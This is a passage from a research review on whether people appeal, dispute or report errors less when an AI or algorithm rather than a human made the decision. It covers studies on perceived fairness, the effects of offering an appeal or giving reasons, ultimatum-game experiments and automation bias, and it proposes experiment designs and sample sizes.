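The clearer the evidence, the closer *w* is to 1. Antoniou's model is about judging someone's work, but the same reasoning applies to refusals. A claimant who knows she has no car has clear evidence, so her general opinion of machines hardly matters. An applicant who can't check a credit score has almost none, so she has to rely on her opinion of machines. Belief in a machine's accuracy would therefore discourage challenges mainly where errors are hard to see.

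### Chatbots

Most of this research describes the machine as an algorithm or a program, with no voice or manner of its own. A conversational system may give a different impression. Antoniou tested the effect of the label alone by asking people to mark five answers about economics as correct or incorrect. Some participants thought human economists had written the answers, and others thought AI chatbots had. Participants didn't systematically favour the economists. But they were only marking answers, and people may react differently when a chatbot refuses them something.

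A warm manner could make a chatbot seem less impartial. Choi and Chao's students thought AI fairer partly because it seemed unemotional, and a chatbot that apologises and sympathises might lose that advantage. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti found that members of protected groups, such as racial minorities, respond more negatively to a discriminating algorithm if it seems to sort people into social categories as humans do. However, when Bigman and colleagues described an algorithm as humanlike, people saw more prejudice in it but were no more outraged on average. Warmth might also persuade people that the chatbot had listened to them and considered their circumstances. They could then be less likely to complain that nobody heard them out, but more likely to suspect favouritism.

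A public accusation of political slant challenges a chatbot's impartiality more directly. The closest evidence is Choi and Chao's last experiment, in which reminding people that AI can be biased narrowed the difference in perceived fairness between AI and humans. Jago and Laurin's participants also lost their preference for algorithms when they learned about the training data. But a general reminder is much milder than a political row about a particular chatbot, and people may believe or dismiss an accusation according to their own politics. Someone who believes the accusation could still trust the chatbot to add up their income. These experiments didn't test a sympathetic chatbot that turned people down or a chatbot accused of slant, so we can only guess how people would respond to either.

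How far a chatbot deserves its reputation depends on the task. *AI as the evaluator*, a paper from the labour economics institute IZA, reports that large language models reproduce familiar human biases when they rate people's work from general impressions. When they are given structured performance data, they are much more accurate than human raters and show no leniency. An employee who has seen a model rank sales figures correctly therefore has little reason to trust its rating of her leadership.

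## Do stated reactions predict real appeals?

Researchers have mostly measured opinions rather than the appeals that overseers count. Their measures fall into five kinds, listed here from least to most similar to filing an appeal.

| Measure | What the person does | Evidence comparing machines with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness rating | Marks a point on a scale | Dozens of experiments, with mixed results |
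| Acceptance | Says how acceptable the outcome is | A handful of experiments |
| Stated intention | Says whether they would complain or appeal | A few experiments, including RAND's large survey |
| Costly appeal in an experiment | Gives up time or money to dispute a real decision | Apparently none |
| Appeal in life | Files one | Counts from companies and agencies, without random assignment |

Choi and Chao's acceptance rating belongs in the second row, and RAND's question about complaining belongs in the third. In the first three rows, participants give up nothing by answering.

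Evidence from real appeals has limits too. Companies and agencies don't choose at random which cases go to software, so a difference in appeals may come from the cases rather than from what people think of machines. Vignette experiments assign people at random, but nobody in them has lost anything. An experiment in which participants had a real loss to contest, and had to spend money or effort to appeal, would avoid both problems.

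Some researchers ask instead how much people value being able to appeal, though people can value a right without ever using it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Xia, Tomaino and colleagues, 2023), 295 people imagined applying for a loan and chose between a human check before the decision and a human review on appeal. Dislike of algorithms pushed people towards the earlier check. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) compares the value job seekers place on an appeal, a bias audit and the chance to opt out of AI.

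Even when people only state their reactions, different measures can lead to opposite predictions. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, told people about John, whom a human or an algorithm had wrongly rejected for a job or a mortgage. The 709 people in the main analysis found the algorithm's mistake less acceptable than the human's and had stronger intentions to act, but they blamed the algorithm less. A researcher would have predicted fewer complaints about algorithms from blame alone, but more from acceptance alone.

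However, none of those intentions was to appeal. For example, participants said whether they would stop using the algorithm or, in the other version, fire the human. Firing someone for one mistake is much harsher than replacing a program, so some participants may have wanted to spare the human. John could have appealed without anyone losing their job.

### From intending to complain to complaining

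People are much more likely to say they would complain than to do it. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange tested this in *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012). An experimenter at a Dutch university asked students to write a statement encouraging others to join a plainly harmful study of sensory deprivation. The students could report the study to a research committee by putting a form in a box. Of 138 students who only heard the situation described, 64.5% said they would report the study. Of the 149 who faced the situation, 9.4% reported it.

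*Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment* (2001), by Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance, compared how women expected to respond to sexual harassment in a job interview with how women actually responded. Among women who imagined an interviewer asking them sexually harassing questions, 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one. When an interviewer asked 25 women such questions in what they thought was a real job interview, all of them answered every question.

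In both studies people had just dealt with someone in authority, and deference or embarrassment probably kept many of them quiet. People may feel less of either when they fill in an online form. Research on other kinds of behaviour finds a smaller gap. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions, many of them about health. On average, a change of 0.66 standard deviations in intention produced a change of 0.36 in behaviour.

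If people overstate their readiness to complain by the same proportion for AI and human decisions, surveys can still show which would draw more complaints. In RAND's scenario about a refused benefit, 87.2% of those who thought the AI's process unfair said they were likely to complain or appeal, compared with 79.8% for the human process. If 10% of the people who said this followed through in each case, 8.7% would challenge the AI and 8.0% the human. But if 10% followed through against the human and only 8% against the AI, the order would reverse, with 7.0% challenging the AI and 8.0% the human.

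It isn't clear whether people who say they would appeal are more likely to do so when the decision came from a machine or from an official. Claimants may give up on appealing a machine's decision because they can't find anyone to talk to. But someone who would be embarrassed to confront an official may not mind filling in a form to contest a decision made by software.

### Disputes that cost something

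There seems to be no published experiment that compares a machine's decisions with a human's and lets people dispute a decision about themselves at some cost. A few experiments have some of these features.

In *School Choice with Appeals* (2026), laboratory participants ranked schools, learned which one they had got, and could appeal a rejection from any school they had ranked higher. Appealing was free but required a short typing task. Two of the ten rounds, drawn at random, counted for payment, so a successful appeal could earn a participant money. The appeal groups differed in the rules for appeals, but not in whether a human or a machine had made the decision.

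Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios also had people write appeals in their content moderation experiment, which compared forms of appeal rather than human and algorithmic decisions. Chugunova and Luhan compared human and algorithmic decisions about real money, but their players could only rate the result, not appeal it.

The *ultimatum game* comes closer to a costly dispute. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally?* (Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza) describes a version in which people were offered 10 cents out of a dollar. Of those who thought the offer came from an AI, 49.2% accepted, compared with 37.5% of those who thought it came from a human. Statistically, people's belief that AI is driven by reason accounted for the difference.

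This supports the idea that people put up with more from a machine, but in other versions of the game the difference ranges from large to almost nothing:

- In *Money talks*, 28 people refused 34% of offers from humans and 18% of offers from computers.
- *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity* also found that people refused more unfair offers from humans.
- In *There's Something about a Fair Split*, a computer sometimes chose in the human proposer's place. People refused 30.5% of its unfair offers, compared with 33.2% of those the human chose.
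- In *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game*, people accepted 53% of offers from computers and 52% of offers from humans.

The largest of these experiments shows a slight difference in the opposite direction. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had ChatGPT make decisions on behalf of a real participant, who received the resulting payment. The lowest offer people would accept averaged 4.17 when ChatGPT made the offer and 4.12 when a human did, a statistically significant but tiny difference. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) likewise found that people consider it equally appropriate to refuse a low offer whether it comes from a human or from a language model acting for a human.

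The results may depend on who profits. Refusing an unfair offer punishes the proposer, and people may see little point in punishing a computer that has no use for money. If a person gets the computer's share, refusing hurts that person. A bank or insurer also gains when its software turns someone down, so the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues is probably the better guide to how people react to ordinary decisions to turn them down. None of these experiments varied only who profited, so this explanation needs testing.

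An appeal also has a different purpose. A player who refuses 10 cents gives up money to punish unfairness, while an applicant appeals in the hope of getting something. Vijayakumar and colleagues conclude that people behave more like the rational agents of economic theory when they deal with AI. A rational agent would take the 10 cents, but would also appeal a wrong rejection whenever the likely gain was worth the effort.

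### Fines, removed posts and exam marks

Records of speeding fines could show whether drivers dispute fines from cameras more often than fines from police officers, but the reasons for any difference would be hard to identify. French traffic cameras generated 14.2 million notices in 2024, more than 13.9 million of them for speeding, according to the national road safety observatory, ONISR (2026). The agency that processes those notices also handles the electronic tickets that officers write (ANTAI, 2025).

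A driver stopped by an officer can argue at the roadside and may get off with a warning, so some disputes end before there is a fine. A camera notice goes by post to the car's owner, who may not have been driving. According to ANTAI (2024), owners can respond by naming another driver or reporting that the car was stolen or sold. These owners object to the fine but not to the camera's measurement, so counting them would inflate the number of challenges to the camera. Owners who deny that the offence happened must pay a deposit before anyone considers their case, which presumably discourages some of them. Officers may also stop mainly the fastest drivers, who face heavier penalties and have more reason to contest them.

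Content moderation has a similar problem beyond YouTube's copyright claims. On any platform where software removes obvious violations and people handle doubtful cases, human decisions will attract more appeals even if users don't care who made them.

The ease of appealing can differ too. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* (Are, 2025) reports interviews with people whose posts or accounts Instagram or TikTok had removed. The platforms' automated appeals created significant barriers for them, particularly for transgender users and sex workers. Early in the pandemic, Facebook sent many human reviewers home and relied more on software. It also lacked the staff to offer appeals in every case, so the large drop in appeals it reported that August is not evidence that users trusted the software.

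Grading is the most promising of the three because a teacher can give a whole class the same test and the same way to appeal. In existing reports, appeal rates vary a lot even when software does the grading. In *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025), language models graded about 850 papers and students submitted 185 appeals, roughly one for every five papers. Of these, 137 (74%) led to a different grade. Students complained, for example, that they had received no credit for partly correct answers. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), nobody in a class of 24 asked for a regrade on any of four AI-assisted assessments, compared with about 20 requests expected at the other course's rate.

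The quality of the grading may explain much of this. On one test in *Beyond Unit Tests*, the system's marks differed from the staff's by an average of only about four points out of 100. Students also don't seem to have been afraid to complain, since they rated their comfort with asking for a regrade at 4.0 out of 5. But only seven answered that survey, and nervous students may have been less likely to respond. A useful comparison would randomly assign each paper to a human or an AI grader and tell the student which one had marked it.

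Tennis is a simpler example of why comparing challenges before and after automation can mislead. For years, players could ask a ball-tracking system to check a line judge's call, and they lost one of a limited number of challenges if the judge was right. At many tournaments, including Wimbledon since 2025, the system now makes the call and players can't challenge it. In Major League Baseball, by contrast, umpires still call balls and strikes, but since 2026 players have been able to ask a tracking system to check them. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that it wins. Challenges ended at those tennis tournaments because the rules changed, which isn't evidence that players think the machine is always right. An agency whose appeals fall after it automates should check whether it also removed a stage of review or shortened a deadline.

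### Good news and bad news

Appeals come almost entirely from people who got bad news, so their reactions matter far more than those of people who got what they wanted. In *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues told participants that either an algorithm or an employee had decided on their application, for example for a loan or a membership, and then asked what they thought of the company. Whether the decision came from an algorithm or an employee affected accepted applicants' opinions more than rejected applicants' opinions.

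According to Rotterdam School of Management (2022), Yalcin's explanation is that people like to take credit for success. Applicants approved by an employee feel that someone recognised their merits, but an algorithm's approval makes them feel like a number. Rejected applicants look for something else to blame to protect their self-esteem. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How do customers feel about algorithms*, co-author Stefano Puntoni says customers then blame the decision-maker "no matter who or what made the decision".

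A study that averages over accepted and rejected participants can therefore exaggerate the effect on appeals. Suppose using an algorithm lowers people's opinion of a company by 0.8 points after an acceptance and 0.2 points after a rejection. If half the participants were accepted, the average drop would be 0.5 points, two and a half times the drop among the people who might appeal.

Opinions of a company are about as indirect a measure of appeals as fairness ratings are. Still, if rejected people do blame a machine about as readily as a human, automation may change the number of appeals very little. In other studies, people did react differently to the two. Employees who lost out in Choi and Chao's study thought the AI fairer, while RAND's respondents thought its refusals much less fair.

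Yalcin and colleagues also found that customers who weren't told who made a decision assumed a human had. A bank that quietly replaces its loan officers with software might therefore see no change in appeals until customers find out, even if they have strong opinions about machines.

### An experiment that would settle the question

To find out whether a machine's reputation changes the number of appeals, researchers need to give people real decisions, randomly vary who they think made them, and count the appeals. They could adapt the task in *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026). Participants wrote image captions, ChatGPT or human evaluators judged the captions, and those in the top 30% for their image earned a bonus.

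The researchers could have both an AI and a human judge every entry and keep only the cases in which both refused the bonus. They would tell each participant about one of the two verdicts, chosen at random. Everyone would hear about a real decision, and the groups would differ only in which judge they heard about. Participants who wanted a review could complete a typing task like the one in *School Choice with Appeals*.

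Captions have no correct answer, so this version couldn't show which refusals were wrong. To show that, the researchers could use questions with definite answers and give both judges an answer key with a few deliberate mistakes, so that both wrongly refuse the same people. Overseers would hear about fewer errors if wrongly refused participants appealed less against the AI, but would lose little if only participants with weak cases did. Everyone wrongly refused should get the bonus afterwards, whether or not they appealed.

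The researchers should ask about fairness only after the deadline for appeals, since the question itself might prompt someone to appeal. Their analysis should include participants who forget who judged them, because real agencies also deal with careless readers. Renier and colleagues excluded people who failed checks on attention or on what they had read, leaving 709 of the 880 recruits in the main analysis. A third group, told nothing about the judge, would show how many appeals to expect when a notice doesn't mention software.

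The experiment would have to be large. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that if the effect exists, the study will detect it four times out of five. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of refused people needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the appeal rates in the two groups. If 10% of people appeal against a human's decision and 8% against an AI's, each group needs about 3,200 people to detect the difference. The same proportional fall takes far fewer people to detect when appeals are common.

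| Appeal rate against a human | Appeal rate against an AI | Refused people needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | about 385 |
| 10% | 8% | about 3,200 |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | about 70,000 |

Choi and Chao's clicking task had 218 students, or 109 per group if split evenly. If 10% of students normally appealed, a difference between groups of that size would show up reliably only if the AI cut that rate to about 1%.

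Researchers could save money by making appeals so easy that half the participants file one, but they would then learn less about an appeals procedure that takes weeks. To detect a fall in the appeal rate from 10% to 8% among people with good cases, they would need 3,200 wrongly refused people in each group. If one refusal in ten were wrong, they would need 32,000 refusals in each group, which is another reason to introduce errors deliberately.

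A study of this size would be useful even if it found no difference. With 3,200 people in each group and appeal rates of 10% in both, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.5 percentage points either way. If the AI's reputation were putting off a fifth of the people who would otherwise appeal, the rates would differ by about 2 points, so finding no difference would make an effect of that size unlikely.

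Large organisations could reach the necessary sample sizes quickly. France issues nearly 39,000 traffic-camera notices a day, and an agency making decisions at that rate could fill even the two groups of 70,000 in four days. The agency could randomly vary how prominently its letters mention the software, but the letters would have to be accurate about who decided each case.

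## Does a fair procedure invite challenges or quiet them?

A lender that wants to hear about its mistakes might put an appeal button on every refusal. Some applicants who would never have found the right form will use the button. But a right of appeal also makes a process seem fairer, and people are more willing to accept a bad result from a process they think is fair. If the button prevents more appeals this way than it prompts, the lender will get fewer appeals than before.

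Research on courts and workplaces suggests that fair procedures can both encourage people to seek a hearing and make them less likely to dispute the result afterward. In experiments on AI decisions, ratings of fairness or legitimacy can rise even when the procedure does nothing to find mistakes.

### Voice that changes nothing

Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted voice because it helped them get a better result. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of three decades of research, describes a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley that tested this. An experimenter set students a workload. Some students had no say. Others heard a demanding but tentative schedule, gave their opinions and got an easier one. The rest heard that the schedule was final, gave their opinions anyway, and then heard the experimenter repeat the schedule.

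Students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings. Those who spoke after it still thought the process was fairer, and felt more in control, than students who had no say, even though the experimenter had told them they couldn't change anything. Lind and his colleagues expected the effect to be stronger when an authority hides the fact that people's opinions won't affect the decision.

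Critics had already argued that authorities could exploit this. Cohen wrote in 1985 that companies could use limited worker participation as a "strategic device to induce loyalty and commitment". Haney argued that America's preoccupation with due process distracts people from large and lasting inequalities. Fox accused researchers in psychology and law of contributing to "false consciousness", including the belief that a fair procedure matters more than a just result. MacCoun traces the idea to Erving Goffman's 1952 essay on how con artists "cool the mark out" by consoling the victim until he accepts his loss and goes home. Goffman thought shops' complaints departments did much the same.

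MacCoun adds two cases from his own circle. In one, a lawyer feared that his client would reject a settlement because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, sat her in the witness chair of an empty courtroom and listened to her story. She then agreed to settle, perhaps on perfectly good terms. In the other, an insurance executive asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings with adjusters more formal, so that fewer clients would contest their claims.

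Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, found that having a say makes people think they will get what they want. If the same is true of appeals, offering applicants an appeal could encourage them to use it.

### What people do after a fair hearing

MacCoun also reviews studies of people's behaviour, all involving decisions made by humans. In federal courts in nine American states, people with civil claims went to arbitration and could reject the award and demand a trial. Whether they accepted it depended more on how fair they had found the procedure than on how much money was at stake (standardised coefficients of .47 and .20). In a survey of 996 workers who had been fired or laid off, how the employer treated them at the time was a better predictor of whether they sued than the sum they expected to win.

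The researchers estimated that honest and respectful treatment would have saved employers $13,200 per dismissal. That treatment may have discouraged hopeless lawsuits and strong ones alike, and employers save money in both cases.

The opposite happened in New Jersey. In the 1980s the state tried to clear a backlog of car accident suits by sending those worth up to 15,000 dollars to simple, non-binding arbitration hearings. Cases took longer instead, because the share that the two sides settled privately fell from 92% to 45%. The share that went to trial was already small and hardly changed. In surveys, plaintiffs and defendants said that telling their side of the story mattered more to them than winning or saving money.

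These findings are compatible if the original decision and the review have separate effects. A considerate dismissal makes a lawsuit less likely, while an inexpensive and dignified hearing attracts people and makes them more willing to accept its result. An appeal button affects how the refusal looks and also gives access to the review, so it could raise or lower the number of appeals. However, the New Jersey litigants had all gone to court already, so their behaviour is weak evidence about people who have not yet complained.

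Fair treatment may also change what people say more than what they do. MacCoun reports a survey of Californians' encounters with police and courts. Fair treatment and trust in the officials' motives predicted reasonably well whether people accepted the outcome (.32 and .46), but poorly whether they complied with it (.06 and .12).

### When acceptance is reasonable

Defenders of fair procedure can reply that many refusals are correct, and that somebody has to miss out when there are too few daycare places. A fair process lets people accept such losses without feeling cheated. If it also catches mistakes, the remaining refusals are more likely to be right, and people have good reason to trust them more.

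Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that regulators should treat acceptance as a goal in itself, because people may resist even an accurate system if they don't recognise its authority. Abiri proposes giving them a "credible second look", with impartial reviewers, published timelines and remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual result. Abiri also warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which an organisation shows off policies and review boards that change little. Abiri cites research in China as evidence that form alone can persuade. It found that legality made even online censorship seem more legitimate, despite the lack of guaranteed rights or independent courts.

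The defence works better for automatic checks than for appeals. Suppose 20 of a lender's 100 refusals are wrong. If a second reader checks them all before the letters go out and catches 15 of the errors, only 5 of the remaining 85 refusals are wrong, or 6%, and applicants have good reason to be less suspicious. If the lender instead offers an appeal that would catch the same 15, all 20 wrong refusals stand until somebody appeals. An applicant who drops the matter because she could have appealed is relying on a safeguard she hasn't used. That makes sense only if other people's appeals have already led the lender to fix the fault.

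A thorough review may not lead to a remedy, either. All six disputes with online platforms in Stewart's collection involved full scrutiny of the algorithm, but the people affected lost every one on points of legal doctrine.

### What an appeal does for a bad outcome

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, measured how much the option to appeal makes companies' automated decisions more acceptable. In each of nine online surveys, roughly 400 to 500 people in the United States read dozens of short invented cases in which a program chose songs or advertisements, removed videos, hired staff or paid insurance claims. Depending on the survey, a case might also mention the outcome, a questionable factor behind the decision, or a safeguard such as a yearly outside audit or an appeal to a review board. Participants rated each decision's legitimacy on a slider from −100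 to +100.

| Decision | No safeguard mentioned | Appeal available |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 33.2 | 35.8 |
| Bad outcome | −4.1 | 17.9 |
| Partly based on the day of the week | −21.9 | −13.1 |
| Partly based on race | −34.1 | −31.9 |
| Partly based on race, bad outcome | −43.6 | −33.2 |

The appeal barely changed the rating of good outcomes but raised the rating of bad ones by 22 points, halving the gap. Older research would predict this. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) argued in *An integrative framework* that the effect of a fair procedure depends on the outcome. Across 45 studies, the effect was typically stronger when people had done badly. A study of 483 people at Dutch court hearings, summarised in *Recent publications on procedural fairness* (2018), likewise found a closer link between perceived fairness and trust in judges when the outcome was unfavourable.

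The pattern is awkward for an overseer because people with bad outcomes are the ones who might appeal. Martin and Waldman's respondents also gave the extra 22 points without learning whether the review board ever changed a decision.

The true effect may be smaller than 22 points. Martin and Waldman got that figure by comparing different surveys, which they ran over four months, so the respondents may have differed too. In one survey, the same people rated some decisions that came with an appeal and others that came only with a notice that a program had decided. They rated the decisions with an appeal 4.5 points higher. They rated decisions with an audit, a human overseer or an impact assessment slightly lower than those with only the notice.

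Martin and Waldman conclude that a company can't make up for using race or an arbitrary factor by offering an appeal. Ratings stayed well below zero even with an appeal, but the appeal raised them modestly when the program had used the day of the week, and by about 10 points when the case mentioned both race and a bad outcome. The comparison that ignored outcomes was the only one in which an appeal made no significant difference to ratings of decisions based on race.

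Reassuringly, procedure didn't excuse a decision that people knew to be unjust, but they knew because the researchers had told them. Svea Ekonomi didn't tell the Finnish borrower that his mother tongue had counted against him. If it had offered him an appeal, he would have seen only a bad outcome and a review board, the combination in which an appeal improved the rating most.

Other research on appeals has had mixed results. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites an experiment in which the ability to contest a decision made the process seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. In Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios's experiment on content moderation, no form of appeal improved participants' opinion of the process. Those participants wrote their own appeals, so perhaps offering an appeal improves onlookers'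 opinion of a process more than that of the people who have to use it.

### Reasons, including empty ones

Giving reasons can have a similar effect. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024), Henning and Langenbach of the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods showed official letters to 4,250 people who matched the German population in age, sex and education. The letters concerned an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's course. Half the participants saw letters signed by an official, and half saw letters describing the decision as fully automated. Participants rated how fair the decision and the applicant's treatment were on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

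Some letters gave only the decision. The others added one of four kinds of reason, and all four raised the ratings.

| What the letter added | Rise in fairness, human decision | Rise in fairness, automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The criteria and the cause of this decision | 0.82 | 1.22 |
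| The criteria and what would have changed this decision | 0.74 | 1.10 |

When decisions came without an individual reason, people rated human decisions about half a point fairer than automated ones. When decisions included one, the gap shrank to 0.17 or 0.21 points, depending on the kind of reason. The gap was no longer statistically significant in the asylum seeker and student cases, but a gap of 0.26 to 0.36 points remained in the daycare case.

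The weakest reason, a statement that the office followed the regulations, is the most troubling. It gives the applicant nothing to check, yet for human decisions it raised the rating nearly half as much as the actual cause did. For automated decisions it still raised the rating about a quarter as much, so Germans may be slightly harder to placate with an empty phrase when a computer decides.

A specific reason isn't evidence that a refusal is correct. In one letter, the office told the mother that the daycare centres she had chosen had no places. If the office had misread its own list, it would have sent the same letter, and she would presumably have found it just as fair. Henning and Langenbach didn't vary whether the reasons were true, so their experiment shows how an agency can make automated refusals more acceptable, but not whether people would still notice the wrong ones.

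A specific reason at least gives her something to dispute if she happens to know that a place is free. The letter about what would have changed the decision is less useful for disputing it, since it told her that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further from home. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates such advice, known as *recourse*, from contestation, in which a person maintains that the decision itself was wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which people must get compelling evidence they can use to demand that the decision be revoked.

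The letter fails by that standard, although participants across the three cases thought this kind of reason was about as fair as a statement of the cause. The letter might even lead a parent with a good case to apply elsewhere instead of challenging the decision.

### What job seekers want from a procedure

If people want an appeal to correct mistakes, they should want it most from an employer that makes many mistakes. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* tested this with 1,919 American job seekers. Each made eight choices between two hiring systems. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and which safeguards they offered.

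| Change to the system | Rise in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human involved in the decision | 27.2 points |
| Human re-review after a rejection (appeal) | 15.6 points |
| Human evaluation on request from the start (opt-out) | 12.9 points |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

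These figures average over people with different preferences, so the researchers warn against reading them as rates of exchange. Adding a human swayed choices about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds, but we can't infer from this how many extra errors a particular applicant would accept to have a human involved.

For a qualified applicant who cares only about getting the job, an appeal that costs nothing to use is worth roughly:

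value of an appeal = P(wrongly rejected) × P(appeal succeeds) × value of the job

Raising wrongful rejections from 10% to 30% triples the first term, so it should triple the value of an appeal if the other terms stay the same. But the effect of an appeal on job seekers' choices hardly changed, and the researchers could rule out a shift of more than 3 percentage points in either direction. The effect of the opt-out was just as steady, and that of the bias audit stayed within 5 points. The error rate had a large effect on which system job seekers chose, so they weren't ignoring it.

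People also seemed to pay little attention to whether a human could catch the AI's mistakes. An official who hears the AI's suggestions before deciding can accept someone the AI would reject, but an official who sees only the applicants the AI has passed can't. People preferred the first arrangement by just 3 points, and the preference didn't grow as errors became more common.

Job seekers may therefore value an appeal partly as a sign of respect. The researchers don't rule out other explanations. People may doubt that an employer with a bad system would run a good appeal, so the more mistakes the system makes, the less they would expect an appeal to fix one. Or they may take the offer of an appeal as a hint that the system is better than its stated error rate. The appeals in the study involved no delay or paperwork.

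The result is still surprising, given a finding by Tyler, Huo and Lind that MacCoun reviews. People choose procedures for the results they expect, and judge them by how they were treated only after they know the outcome. The job seekers did not have an outcome yet. If they already liked an appeal equally from a careless employer and a careful one, an employer could win their goodwill with an appeal that corrects very little.

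### Telling earned acceptance from unearned

Acceptance is earned if people are less willing to accept a decision when it is wrong. People notice some mistakes under any procedure, so a fair test has to compare the same decisions with and without a safeguard, such as an appeal or a better decision letter. If the safeguard makes people more willing to accept correct refusals, it does no harm and may prevent needless disputes. But if it also makes them more willing to accept wrong refusals, it discourages people with good grounds for a challenge from making one.

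Counting appeals won't show the difference. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 refusals, 1,000 of them wrong, and tries two new letters, one that only reassures people and one that gives details they can check.

| | Old letter | Reassuring letter | Checkable letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals from people wrongly refused | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Appeals from people correctly refused | 360 | 180 | 180 |
| All appeals | 410 | 210 | 260 |
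| Overturn rate, if reviewers are always right | 12% | 14% | 31% |

Both new letters reduce appeals, and an agency that wanted fewer appeals would prefer the reassuring one. The overturn rate also improves slightly under that letter, even though the agency learns of 20 fewer errors.

Research on criminal trials suggests that people can still object to a wrong decision after a fair procedure if they know the truth. In an experiment by Skitka and Houston that MacCoun describes, the fairness of the trial affected what people thought of the verdict when the case was ambiguous. When they had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they thought a conviction was unfair however well the court had conducted the trial. Martin and Waldman's respondents reacted in much the same way to the use of race. Most people who are refused a loan or a benefit are closer to the ambiguous case. Researchers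 therefore need to include some wrong decisions without telling participants, and test whether the procedure itself helps them discover the errors.

Henning and Langenbach's design would need only a small change. Participants could receive a file on the family's application along with the letter, and half the files would show a free place at one of the daycare centres. If an individual reason raised fairness ratings equally in both halves, the extra acceptance would not depend on whether the file supported the decision. Researchers could also count appeals in an experiment with real losses, such as a bonus that depends on a marked test.

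Such a study should also ask people whether they think the refusal was right, because people may stay silent about a decision they don't accept. In the job-seeker study, 7.8% of people doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but intended to apply to employers that used it.

An agency could run the test on its own decisions without planting any errors. It would send the old and new letters at random, wait for the appeal deadline to pass, and have experts re-examine a random sample of refusals, including ones nobody appealed, much as HHS OIG did with Medicare denials. The agency could then see how many of the wrongly refused people had appealed under each letter. It should correct the decisions for those who had not.

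## Do users and staff report a trusted system's mistakes?

An agency that gets few appeals may still learn about its system's errors from staff and users. Clerks, teachers and doctors work with software's output every day, and members of the public use programs that crop their photographs or answer their questions. If these people report mistakes, it matters less that refused applicants don't appeal. But if they trust the system as much as the applicants do, the agency may get no reports either.

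A clerk sees many cases, often with the file next to the machine's output, and can compare the two, which an applicant can't do. But the clerk also has a workload and a manager, and may be held responsible if overriding the software turns out badly. Someone using a chatbot at home answers to nobody and can repeat a query to check a suspicion, but gains very little by reporting a mistake to the company.

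### Missing an error and keeping quiet about one

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in medical software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. One measure, described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), is how often somebody judges a case correctly, then switches to the machine's wrong answer.

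According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people follow wrong advice from a machine because they overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. Either way, they don't believe there is anything to report. People can also know that an output is wrong but say nothing because reporting it takes time, might annoy a manager or seems pointless. Most experiments record only the final answer, so their results don't show which of these failures occurred.

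A conscientious clerk who corrects a system's errors without reporting them can leave its overseer as badly informed as a careless clerk would. In an invented example, a clerk handles 100 wrong outputs, recognises and corrects 60, and reports 6 of those to the overseer. If the clerk trusted the system less and recognised 80, the overseer would hear of 8 at the same reporting rate. If the clerk still recognised only 60 but reported half of them, the overseer would hear of 30.

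### What reviewers miss

Some of the largest effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
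|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The experiment doesn't show how many of them noticed something odd but trusted the machine over their own judgment.

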